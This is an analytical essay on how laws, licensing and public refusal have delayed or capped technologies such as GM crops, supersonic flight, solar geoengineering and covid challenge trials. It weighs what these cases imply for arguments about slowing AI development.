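# Technologies capped by regulation or public refusal, and what they imply for slowing AI

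## How friction can delay a technology or cap it

Some technologies work, and companies or governments are ready to supply them, yet they spread far less than they could because laws forbid them or people will not accept them. Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a technology among the people, firms or countries that could use it. Friction is anything other than technical failure or plain cost that slows or stops use, such as a law, a licensing procedure, the threat of lawsuits, protest, shoppers' refusal to buy, or a profession's disapproval. Friction can delay a technology, so that it reaches the same level of use later than it otherwise would, or cap it at a lower level.

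Discussions of caps often cite five cases. European governments and shoppers have largely refused genetically modified crops, which farmers in the Americas grow on a large scale. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over its land in 1973 and proposed lifting the ban in June 2026 (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). Regulators in many countries allow food irradiation, which uses ionising radiation to kill microbes and insects, but few shops sell irradiated food. Many countries outlaw human cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of another person. Most countries with laws on the subject prohibit heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change.

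People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) study these cases because many of them want more time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, without harmful aims of their own. They fear that AI will become dangerous before researchers solve it. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, objected to the common assumption that slowing a technology would be radical and unheard-of. She listed genetically modified food, cloning and the genetic manipulation of humans among the valuable technologies that worries about safety or ethics had drastically slowed. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* grew out of the same interest. It collects cases in which someone could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others.

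By contrast, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that bans delay technologies but don't prevent them. The two camps are partly arguing about different things, since someone who wants time for alignment research might be content with a long enough delay.

### The S-shaped curve

Use of a successful technology usually traces an S over time. A few people adopt it, their example and the falling price draw in others, and growth slows as the supply of people who have yet to adopt runs down. The standard formula for this is the logistic curve:

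A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here A(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by year t, and K is the final level, or ceiling. The speed is r. While use is still small, it multiplies by about e^r each year, so r = 0.25 means growth of about 28% a year. The midpoint, t0, is the year in which use reaches half of K and is growing fastest.

*Hybrid Corn*, by the economist Griliches (1957), is the classic demonstration that adoption of a technology can be delayed or capped. Hybrid corn is seed from a cross between inbred lines, and American farmers of the time expected it to raise yields by about a fifth. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land under hybrid seed in each of 31 states and found that three numbers (a starting date, a speed and a ceiling) summarised almost all of the data. In Iowa the share rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940, with a fitted ceiling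 of 100%. Alabama started about twelve years after Iowa, adopted hybrid seed at half the speed and had a ceiling of 80%. Louisiana's ceiling was 53%.

Friction can act on any of the three parameters in the formula. If it postpones the start, t0 moves later and the whole curve shifts to the right. If it lowers r, it also causes a delay. For a technology that starts from a given share A(0), the midpoint falls at t0 = (1/r) × ln(K/A(0) − 1), so halving r doubles the time to the midpoint. A technology that begins at 0.044% of its market with a ceiling of 80% reaches its midpoint in year 15 at r = 0.5 and in year 30 at r = 0.25. It ends at 80% in both cases, because only friction that lowers K changes the final share.

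Technologies can spread at very different speeds without any friction. Stokey's *Technology Diffusion* (2020) reviews Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of twelve major innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads. Each innovation eventually reached all the large firms in its industry, but the time for half the firms to adopt ranged from under a year to fifteen years, with an average of 7.8. After five years, some of the twelve were nearly universal while others appeared stalled.

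### Two technologies that look alike in year 10

Now suppose that friction has delayed one technology and capped another. The delayed one has K = 80%, r = 0.25 and its midpoint in year 30. The capped one has K = 5%, the same speed, and its midpoint in year 18.5. The formula gives these shares of potential users:

| Year | Delayed technology | Capped technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.05% |
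| 5 | 0.15% | 0.17% |
| 10 | 0.54% | 0.53% |
| 15 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 40% | 4.7% |
| 50 | 79% | 5.0% |

For the first nine years the capped technology is slightly ahead. The two are equal in year 10, but their eventual levels differ by a factor of sixteen.

The early figures match because, while use is tiny compared with K, the formula reduces to A(t) ≈ K × e^(−r × t0) × e^(rt). The ceiling and the midpoint appear only as a product, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint gives the same early figures as a low ceiling with an early one. At r = 0.25, moving the midpoint later by ln(16)/0.25, or about 11 years, offsets a ceiling 16 times as high. The only early sign of the cap is slightly slower growth. Between years 9 and 10, use grows by 28% in the delayed case and by 25% in the capped one. Survey errors of 10% in each year's use would hide that difference.

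*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that the difficulty is general. Early data reveal a lot about the growth rate but almost nothing about the ceiling or the midpoint. Better measurement would not always help. The paper constructs a family of S-curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. For these curves, even unlimited, error-free data from the early stretch fit a ceiling of 1 and a ceiling of 5 equally well.

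How long must one wait, then? *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, which rests on some 35,000 fits to simulated data, offers a rule of thumb. If the data cover at least half the range of the curve, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error on the ceiling will be under 20%, with 90% confidence. For the delayed technology in the table, half the range means year 30. (Griliches had it easier: he estimated his ceilings by eye, from curves that had mostly run their course.)

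Curve-fitting also tends to put the ceiling too low. Fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, according to *Forecasting* (2020), and noisier data make the bias worse. Sandberg and colleagues observe that early estimates of the ceiling gravitate towards twice the current level. In year 20, such an estimate would put the delayed technology's ceiling at about 12%, when the true figure is 80%. Someone who fits a curve to a slow technology is therefore more likely to mistake a delay for a cap than the reverse, which is a reason for some suspicion about the cases that people cite as caps.

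### A test for a cap

If the early figures settle nothing, a claim that friction has capped a technology needs other support. Three conditions should hold together:

1. The technology works, and someone offers it or would offer it if allowed.
2. Its use stays far below the level in comparable places, or far below what its costs would support.
3. Friction explains the gap better than cost does.

Low or slow use of a technology does not by itself show that friction capped or delayed it. The ceiling on hybrid corn use in Louisiana was about half of Iowa's, but Griliches traced the differences in ceilings in good part to profit, since hybrids raised a farmer's profit less on poor corn land than in the Corn Belt. The South also started late because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region and had no satisfactory ones for the South before the middle 1940s, not because its farmers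 were stubborn. The tractor is a similar case. It went on sale in the United States around 1910, hardly spread before 1920, and took until about 1960 to displace the horse. Stokey reports that this slowness puzzled economists for a long time, until Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri showed that the relative costs of tractors and horses, including the farm wages each required, accounted for it well.

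The opposite error is to assume that any abandoned technology must have been a poor one. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of technology governance, warns in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that when a state drops a project out of concern about its risks, later observers easily conclude that it was never viable. The warning is fair, but it is hard to tell restrained technologies from poor ones, even among his own examples. He lists early electric cars as a technology held back by local taste, because American buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. But the batteries of the 1900s also gave electric cars a short range, so counting them as a case of friction requires showing that taste mattered more than the batteries.

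A technology can be worth a great deal to society but very little to any particular supplier. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the example of covid vaccines. Faster trials could have saved many thousands of lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from them. The essay treats this uncertainty over who could profit as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Where no supplier stood to gain, low use may have little to do with laws or protest.

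Whether friction has delayed a technology or capped it also depends on the place and the date. A ban in one country may leave use elsewhere unchanged or even push it there, an effect known as leakage, so a cap on Europe's use of a crop may do little to limit its use worldwide. Ceilings can change over time. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, compared the ordinary logistic curve with a version that lets the ceiling shift and lets users give the technology up. The flexible version better fitted the spread of semi-dwarf wheat in the United States. Friction can also raise or lower a ceiling. Supersonic flight over American land has been banned for 53 years, but if the ban is lifted and the aircraft sell, historians may describe the whole period as a long delay.

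### Kinds of friction

A legal ban is the simplest kind. In the country that imposes it, K drops to whatever smugglers and exempt users account for. Bans are convenient to study because they have a start date and sometimes an end date. Even a mistaken belief in a ban can deter people. Maas notes that for centuries English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because many wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

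Costly approval rules allow a technology in principle but make each use of it slow or expensive. Grace estimated that complying with data-protection and research-ethics rules took more than half the effort of an innocuous survey she ran. Such rules add a fixed cost to every product or project. Large markets can cover that cost and are mainly delayed, while small ones may never open. AI Impacts points out that the officials who apply the rules take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit for approving something that goes well. A ban can also become an approval rule. The American proposal on supersonic flight, as Revell (2026) described it in *'Lightning speed'*, would replace the current ban with noise standards.

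Consumer refusal can cap a technology without any law. If only a tenth of shoppers will buy a product, it can't exceed a tenth of the market, however cheap it becomes. Consumer refusal is one form of public refusal, which covers buyers, voters or professionals who decline a legal technology or press for a ban on it. It is also the hardest form to observe. A shop that never stocks irradiated fruit has no record of customers turning it down, and the retailer may be wrong about what they would buy.

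Professional taboo takes effect earliest, often before there is a product to refuse. The best documented example is geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet by means such as reflecting sunlight. According to AI Impacts, opposition from climate scientists and campaigners effectively prevented research on it for decades. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. It seems a taboo can hold for a generation and then give way very fast, at least in publishing. Nobody has yet deployed geoengineering at scale.

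These kinds of friction reinforce one another. Public alarm leads to approval rules, and the rules are then stronger because breaking them brings disgrace. AI Impacts doubts that Pfizer would have faced only a fine if it had infected volunteers with covid in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, and thinks the company might not have survived.

### Development and deployment

Friction can hinder a technology's development, meaning the research and engineering that make it more capable or cheaper, or its deployment, meaning its use. The 1973 American ban restricted deployment, since it limited where civil aircraft could fly supersonically but left engineers free to design quieter ones. Opposition to geoengineering has restricted development by stopping small experiments. AI Impacts notes that this opposition is circular, because opponents argue that nobody has shown geoengineering to be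 safe, but the experiments would have supplied the missing evidence.

Jeffrey Heninger, who researched the AI Impacts cases, argues in *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can prevent its spread. Inventing something takes capital, skilled people and the prospect of legal profit, and places that ignore international rules seldom have all three. Copying takes much less, because the designs already exist and the benefits are clear. On this view, restricting development works better than restricting deployment, which leaves a working technology available to anyone willing to break the rules.

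Limiting deployment can also slow development. Sales pay for research, and for many technologies the cost of each unit falls as producers make more of them, a pattern called the experience curve. Such limits can make it harder to tell whether a technology was capped. After decades of little use, a technology may be expensive because few people were allowed to build it, and someone who compares prices only then will attribute its failure to cost rather than to the restrictions.

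With AI, the boundary between development and deployment is blurred. A company can deploy a system by releasing it to the public or by using it internally, perhaps for research towards the next system. A rule that governs only public release does not restrict internal use. AI Impacts is very uncertain how far limits on deployment would hinder the development of dangerous AI, partly because that development might advance with little deployment, and partly because it is unclear where testing a system stops and deploying it begins.

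## The argument that bans only delay a technology

Barnett and colleagues believe that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides. In terms of the S-curve, they think friction can move the midpoint but not the ceiling, which physics and economics set. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their October 2025 essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there, so they gain if talented people believe that automation is coming anyway. Their argument is still better than its most sweeping sentences suggest, and it needs an answer.

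### Inventions that arrive on schedule

Inventions depend on earlier inventions, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Barnett and colleagues argue that once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon takes the next step, and it hardly matters who. Their recent example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough computing power for such a language model had existed only since about 2020.

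Their main evidence is that different people have often made the same discovery at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones, though accounts differ on who filed first. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such coincidences were normal in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

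Kelly also cites two studies. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists, 62% believed that someone else had anticipated their work at least once. Adam Jaffe of Brandeis University studied patent disputes between near-simultaneous inventors. In 45% of the disputes, both sides could prove that they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70% they could prove it within a year.

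Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing apart from Europe for over 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, a concept of zero, and a monarch with tax collectors and a standing army.

If Bell had given up, the world would still have had telephones, because Gray was working on them. One inventor's scruples therefore change little, but a law applies to Bell and Gray alike. Simultaneous invention shows at most that a ban has to cover everyone who could build the technology. It is not evidence of what happens when they all face the same penalty.

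The statistics of multiple discovery also imply that people miss some discoveries. Kelly reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton examined 1,546 cases and found that the number of independent discoverers per discovery followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern of rare chance events in a large pool. If, for illustration, each possible discovery has one discoverer on average, the share with exactly k discoverers is e^(−1)/k!, so 37% of possible discoveries have none, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. Somebody may make the missing discoveries later, but historians can't list them until then.

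Different groups can invent the same thing and use it differently. During the Second World War, six teams working in isolation in four countries each derived the formula for the critical mass of a nuclear chain reaction. Only two of them used it in their experiments, and one of those two built the bomb. Drago gives an older example in *Technocalvinism* (2025). Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions on which civilisations converge, but the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys and never on carts, even though the Maya built long raised roads. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals, but Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow. As far as anyone knows, nobody had banned carts, so the example is evidence against a fixed order of technologies but not much evidence about restrictions.

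### Close substitutes and slow payoffs

Barnett and colleagues expect readers to raise nuclear power and human cloning as counterexamples, and their answer narrows the thesis considerably. They say restraint is easy when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn coal, oil or gas, or build dams. They think the real test is a technology that nothing can replace, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They attribute restraint on human cloning to its slow payoff. Even a perfected technique would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful advantage, and only about one human generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

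The remaining claim is that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers its adopters "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". This claim matters most for caps, and it could be true even if technologies did not arrive in a fixed order. It rests on the idea that those who abstain will lose to competitors who adopt the technology, and soon enough for the people in charge to care. A close substitute removes most of that loss, and a slow payoff means the loss falls on later leaders.

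Nuclear weapons are less convincing evidence that bans only delay a technology than they first appear. Nine countries have them, far fewer than could build them, so arms control may well have limited how many countries acquired them, even though it didn't stop every country.

Two of the three, Erdil and Besiroglu, had made a similar but more hedged case in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), where they asked what might stop AI from lifting world output 30% above its previous peak in a single year. They thought regulation might delay such growth but was unlikely to block it. They expected AI rules to be imperfect, like nuclear arms control, because the economic and military rewards would be so large. They granted that large computing centres are easy to regulate, but expected enforcement to get harder as training became cheaper. They admitted that history offers little guidance,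 since few technologies, if any, could have raised output tenfold. The closest parallels they found were Neolithic farming technologies and the machines of the Industrial Revolution, and the restriction they examined was Britain's attempt to stop those machines from leaving the country.

### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

Parliament passed ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines, according to Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973). It lifted the restrictions on emigration in the mid-1820s and the last controls on machine exports in 1843.

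The laws did not cap the technology. William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, and his sons were building cotton-spinning equipment in Belgium from 1799, according to *A History of Western Society*. Samuel Slater, an overseer in an English mill, memorised the details of Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machine. He then passed himself off as a farmer and sailed for America, where there were bounties for anyone who brought in textile technology (National Park Service). His mill in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, began operating on 20 December 1790 (Library of Congress, *First American Cotton Mill*).

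Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the ban failed to slow the spread of these machines meaningfully, but that is harder to establish. The first permanent American cotton-spinning mill came in 1790, 21 years after Arkwright's water frame, and several other attempts had failed before it. In 1783 a spinning mule, a more advanced machine, reached Philadelphia from England, but a local mechanic could not assemble it. Jeremy uses the episode to show that a new machine was of little use abroad without someone who already understood it. In that respect the ban on emigration had the right target. The simpler spinning jenny spread faster. James Hargreaves patented it in 1770, and an English immigrant had built one in Philadelphia by 1775.

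It is not known how much of the 21 years was due to the law. Jeremy attributes the timing to markets and technical constraints as well as to official efforts. In a later paper, *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, he calls secretiveness the greatest barrier to the spread of the machines. Many British mill owners built high walls and turned strangers away, and they would presumably have done so without any statute. The delay may have been as long as two decades for one important machine in one country.

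By 1843 the government thought the ban on exporting machines was useless. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Dalhousie told the House of Lords that exporters sent machines abroad in pieces, and that customs officers could not treat any single piece as a prohibited article. But Dalhousie was arguing for repeal. The Earl of Stanhope, who opposed it, pointed out that if smugglers already supplied foreigners, repeal could hardly bring the great increase in exports that ministers also promised. Dalhousie also said that Belgian, French and American machines were more expensive than British ones and of lower quality. Sixty years of smuggling had not closed that gap, though Britain's coal and iron may account for some of it.

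The ban may also have strengthened foreign competitors. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* records that Manchester machine makers complained in 1826 that they could not fill foreign orders worth £20,000, while foreign agents hired their workers to build the same machines abroad. One member of Parliament recalled that when Britain stopped selling France copper sheathing for ships after the American war, the French set up their own factories and Rouen became a formidable competitor.

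### Printing presses and encryption

Barnett and colleagues also cite the Catholic monarchies of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, which tried to limit the printing press through licensing and censorship but failed to curtail Protestantism. The growth of a religion is an odd measure of a restriction on presses. Kings had uses for printing, so they licensed printers to control what was printed. By that standard, the results were mixed. Protestantism took over much of northern Europe but never gained much ground in Spain or Italy, and the French crown went on censoring books until the Revolution of 1789. These states also persecuted Protestants directly, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to censorship. The case shows that rulers could not keep a set of ideas out of all of Europe, but it is much weaker evidence about attempts to stop a technology. Francis I of France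 did forbid all printing in January 1535, on pain of hanging, but he suspended the edict the next month, too soon to show whether he could have enforced it.

Encryption fits the thesis better. At the start of the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper Chip, a device that would scramble phone calls but leave the government a way to listen. Barnett and colleagues say that these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. That is true of the chip, which was defunct by 1996, but Washington did not substantially relax the export controls until 2000. They also mention the prosecution of developers, but in the best-known case, prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years and then dropped the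 investigation without charging him.

While the controls lasted, American firms sold foreigners web browsers with deliberately weak keys, so many ordinary users got strong encryption some years late. The controls set no lasting ceiling, as the narrow claim would predict, since nothing else does the job of encryption and its benefit is immediate. Software can also be copied almost for free, which made smuggling far easier than it was for Slater.

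Barnett and colleagues picked these three cases because the restrictions failed, so the cases cannot show how often restrictions fail. They are also limited as evidence about caps, because both the governments and the people they restricted wanted the technology. British ministers, American officials and Catholic kings wanted it themselves and tried to control what other people did with it, and some of those people would pay smugglers or risk prison for it. When shoppers turn down a food or doctors decline to perform a procedure, there may be no such demand.

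### Drago's objection

Luke Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models meant to serve individual users, so he too has a commercial interest in the argument. He named Mechanize's outlook after John Calvin, who taught that God decides in advance whom to save. He mainly objects that nobody could refute this outlook. If a society goes without a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say it offered no decisive advantage, and if the technology spreads, they can say it did. They would then be judging how useful a technology is by what happened to it.

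The charge that this argument can't be tested applies more to cloning than to nuclear power, because we can check what coal and gas cost in a country without knowing whether it built reactors. But defenders who say one generation is too short to judge a ban could say the same about two generations in 2050.

Drago also thinks it odd to recruit people to an inevitable cause. Barnett and colleagues say the real choice is whether to hasten automation or leave it to others, which answers this objection because an event can be certain while its date depends on effort. But if a few engineers can bring the date forward, restrictions can presumably push it back, and that may be enough for people who want time for alignment research.

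Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power long before either could compete with fossil fuels, and now both can. He takes this as proof that people can steer technology. The example is compatible with the narrow claim, since a cheap substitute is what makes it possible to restrain fossil fuels. But it shows that policy partly determines the supply of substitutes, so a technology that nobody can restrain today may become easier to restrain after someone pays to develop an alternative.

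The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit raises a different objection in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He grants that humanity coordinates poorly at present, but argues that it may be getting better at it and that a civilisation that acted with intention could choose its technologies. Past cases cannot settle whether he is right.

### A version that history could refute

Drago's main complaint is much weaker if the terms are defined before anyone looks at the outcome. The narrow thesis then predicts that friction will delay but not cap a technology that has no close substitute when the restriction begins and would bring its adopters a large gain within a few years. Barnett and colleagues set no deadline, but they excuse cloning on the ground that one generation is too short for a slow payoff, so a generation, or about 30 years, seems a fair limit for a fast one. If friction kept the use of such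 a technology low for 30 years in places that could afford it, that would be strong evidence against the thesis.

Evidence for the size of the payoff has to come from outside the technology's own record of adoption, such as from profits in countries that allowed it or cost estimates made before the ban. Who gains also matters, because rivals put little pressure on those who abstain when most of the benefit would go to the public, as perhaps with faster covid vaccine trials.

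Several of the usual examples are technologies with close substitutes, so they cannot refute the narrow thesis. Airlines that cannot fly supersonic jets over land use ordinary jets, and farmers who cannot plant genetically modified seed use conventional seed. But a lasting cap on even one such technology would refute the broader claim that bans can only delay a technology.

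## The argument that societies do give up technologies

Barnett and colleagues based their case on restrictions that failed. Katja Grace, Matthijs Maas and the AI Impacts researchers have collected examples of technologies that people held back, and they conclude that profit and power are weaker incentives than claims that technology is inevitable suggest.

Grace thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people believe. One of her examples is vaccines against group A strep, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She says the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She also points to penicillin, which faced no opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections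 were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Penicillin supports her argument by showing that a huge benefit does not guarantee a prompt effort to develop a technology. But it also weakens her argument, because penicillin sat idle for a decade without any opponents. When a technology that does have opponents sits idle, they may have had little to do with the delay.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the book's website, they make a blunter case, pointing out that the United States tightly regulates new drugs, housing, childcare and dozens of other industries, and that every state makes hairdressers pass a licensing exam. Soares and Yudkowsky think much of this regulation does more harm than good, which helps their argument because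 it means governments can hold back even useful things. They believe people could stop AI too if enough of them understood the threat. However, most of these rules slow an activity or raise its price without capping it.

### Restraint leaves few records

Maas uses "restraint" to mean a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. The examples in his Verfassungsblog essay include Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which never got past the design stage, and radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. His longer list has about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more analysis.

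He thinks even a long list understates how often restraint happens, because histories cover the weapons that spread and rarely mention the ones nobody built. Suppose people seriously tried to restrain 100 technologies and succeeded with 40. If historians know about 90% of the failures but only a quarter of the successes, they will count 54 failures and 10 successes, and will put the success rate at 16% instead of 40%.

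Maas warns that historians may also mistake deliberate restraint for failure. He grants that governments dropped some projects because they thought them unworkable, and that political infighting or diplomatic haggling explains other cases. He claims only that a few of the decisions on his long list reflected real concern about risks, treaties, a country's standing or public opinion. We also cannot tell from the list how large the bias is, because Maas looked for cases of restraint, much as Barnett and colleagues looked for its failures, and nobody has counted all the technologies that people tried to restrain.

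Nuclear weapons come closest to having a full count of programmes, including abandoned ones. Maas reports that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so about a quarter of the programmes led to a lasting arsenal. The abandoned programmes matter because Barnett and colleagues use nuclear weapons as their own example of a technology that nothing can replace. They could reply that the count includes programmes that governments merely considered, and that some countries had a partial substitute, such as the United States' promise to defend South Korea while pressing it to give up its programme. But Sweden gave up its programme without belonging to an alliance.

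### Solar geoengineering

The best-known proposal for solar geoengineering is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. Volcanoes have shown that such particles can cool the planet. Hester and Segall note in *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (2026) that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo lowered global temperatures by roughly 0.5°C for about two years. Jeffrey Heninger estimates in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) that spraying would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

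The comparison makes geoengineering look better than it should because it counts only direct costs. Heninger also estimates indirect costs, mainly from weaker solar power and perhaps poorer crops, at up to about $100 billion a year. If they were that high, the benefits would be roughly 9 to 100 times the total cost, compared with 100 to 10,000 times the direct costs alone. Geoengineering would still be a very good bargain if the estimates are right. Heninger believes that its risks are much smaller than those of letting warming continue, but Hester and Segall, who want more research, stress how uncertain the side effects are. Temperatures could also rise rapidly if spraying stopped abruptly.

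The long taboo on publishing about solar geoengineering ended in 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay in *Climatic Change* that took the idea seriously. Papers then multiplied, but outdoor experiments remained rare. Heninger found two attempts to test stratospheric spraying between 2010 and 2023, both cancelled. In 2012 a British team called off a plan to pump water up a hose to a balloon, amid a patent dispute and worries that no rules existed for such tests. In 2021 a Harvard group cancelled a balloon flight in Sweden after the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people there, objected. The flight would have tested equipment without releasing particles. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

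*Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*, from the Federation of American Scientists, which favours research, gives a wider count. It cites a non-profit group that tracks outdoor geoengineering experiments of all kinds and lists 14 for 2008 to 2028, of which researchers have completed three. The city council in Alameda, California, voted unanimously against a test of brightening clouds with sea salt. According to the Federation, the council objected less to the idea than to learning of the experiment so late.

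Heninger argues that each of these barriers protects the next. Without papers nobody proposes experiments, and without experiments no large country will risk deployment.

Since 2023 the technology has met different opponents. Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 American states to prohibit solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. Some supporters of these bills believe the false "chemtrails" theory that the trails behind aircraft contain toxic chemicals. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida made some of these activities a felony with fines of up to $100,000. It has recorded no violations, and in 68 years its environmental regulator had never received an application to modify the weather. Hester and Segall's total includes the 2026 sessions. By the Federation's count, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills in those sessions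 and passed only one, probably Louisiana Legislature's *SB189* (2026), which forbids people to release chemicals by burning fuel for the express purpose of changing the temperature.

Meanwhile the scientific taboo has weakened further. Hundreds of researchers signed a call for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which would end public funding for research on the technology. But in October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day conference on deliberate intervention in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The start-up Make Sunsets has already released small amounts of reflective material without seeking public support.

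Friction clearly delayed research on geoengineering, by decades for papers and by at least some years for experiments, but it is less clear whether it has delayed deployment. Rick Korzekwa, who summarised Heninger's cases for AI Impacts, is not surprised that nobody has deployed the technology, because it would take effect within months or years and the costs of warming are not yet very high. A government could sensibly wait, so it is too early to say that friction has capped the use of geoengineering.

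### Challenge trials for covid vaccines

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease. The usual final test of a vaccine is slower because researchers give tens of thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo, then wait for enough of them to fall ill. In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and two colleagues proposed replacing this stage with a challenge trial for covid vaccines, which they thought could save months and many thousands of lives.

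British researchers infected the first volunteers in the first covid challenge trial in March 2021, three months after the FDA authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) describes how others held back. Pfizer and Moderna told Congress in July 2020 that they had no plans for such trials. Anthony Fauci of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) called them a "Plan C or D". Johnson & Johnson paid for a suitable strain of the virus but finished its ordinary trial before the strain was ready.

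The known risk of death for volunteers was small. The British team admitted only people whose risk was no higher than that of a healthy 30-year-old, which it put at 1 in 250,000 for death and 1 in 4,902 for a stay in hospital. At that rate, the chance that any of the 36 volunteers would die was at most about 1 in 7,000. Rohrig and Eyal report in *A new day for human challenge trials?* that about half caught the virus and none reported a major health problem after 180 days, though some partly lost their sense of smell. Both have ties to 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for challenge trials. In 2020 doctors knew much less about covid's lasting effects, which was a fair reason for caution.

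Korzekwa thinks challenge trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month. Rosenheck doubts they would have helped much. The US government spent over $18 billion on testing and making vaccines, and the virus was spreading so fast that Pfizer's and Moderna's ordinary trials, which began in late July, had results by November. A challenge trial would first have needed a purpose-made strain, a safe dose and ethical approval.

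Advocates can reply that official reluctance slowed preparation. Fauci did not ask for a trial plan until July. But the British, who were keen, took about ten months from their first official steps in May 2020 to infect their first volunteers. At that pace, an American team that started in March would have reached the same point in January 2021, too late to help. It would have had to work about twice as fast to beat the ordinary trials. The refusal may have caused a delay of a few months or none at all.

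Societies have not given up challenge trials in general, either. Korzekwa counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, covering 25 pathogens, although Heninger writes in *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that regulation has almost eliminated them. Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes them as standard practice for testing vaccines against malaria and dengue. The ethical objection is narrower than Heninger suggests. Many ethicists accept deliberate infection when the disease is mild or doctors can treat it, but early in the pandemic covid was neither reliably mild nor treatable.

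### Mirror bacteria

Scientists have also tried to stop a technology before it exists. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called on researchers not to create one, and on funders not to pay for the work, without compelling evidence that it would be safe. They feared that immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria would fail to recognise such an organism, so it could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

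Some of the signatories were giving up their own plans. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell until she studied the risks. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research to rule out. Few people want to ban individual mirror molecules, which may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that builds proteins, is harder to judge, because it could help researchers make those molecules but would also be a step towards a mirror bacterium.

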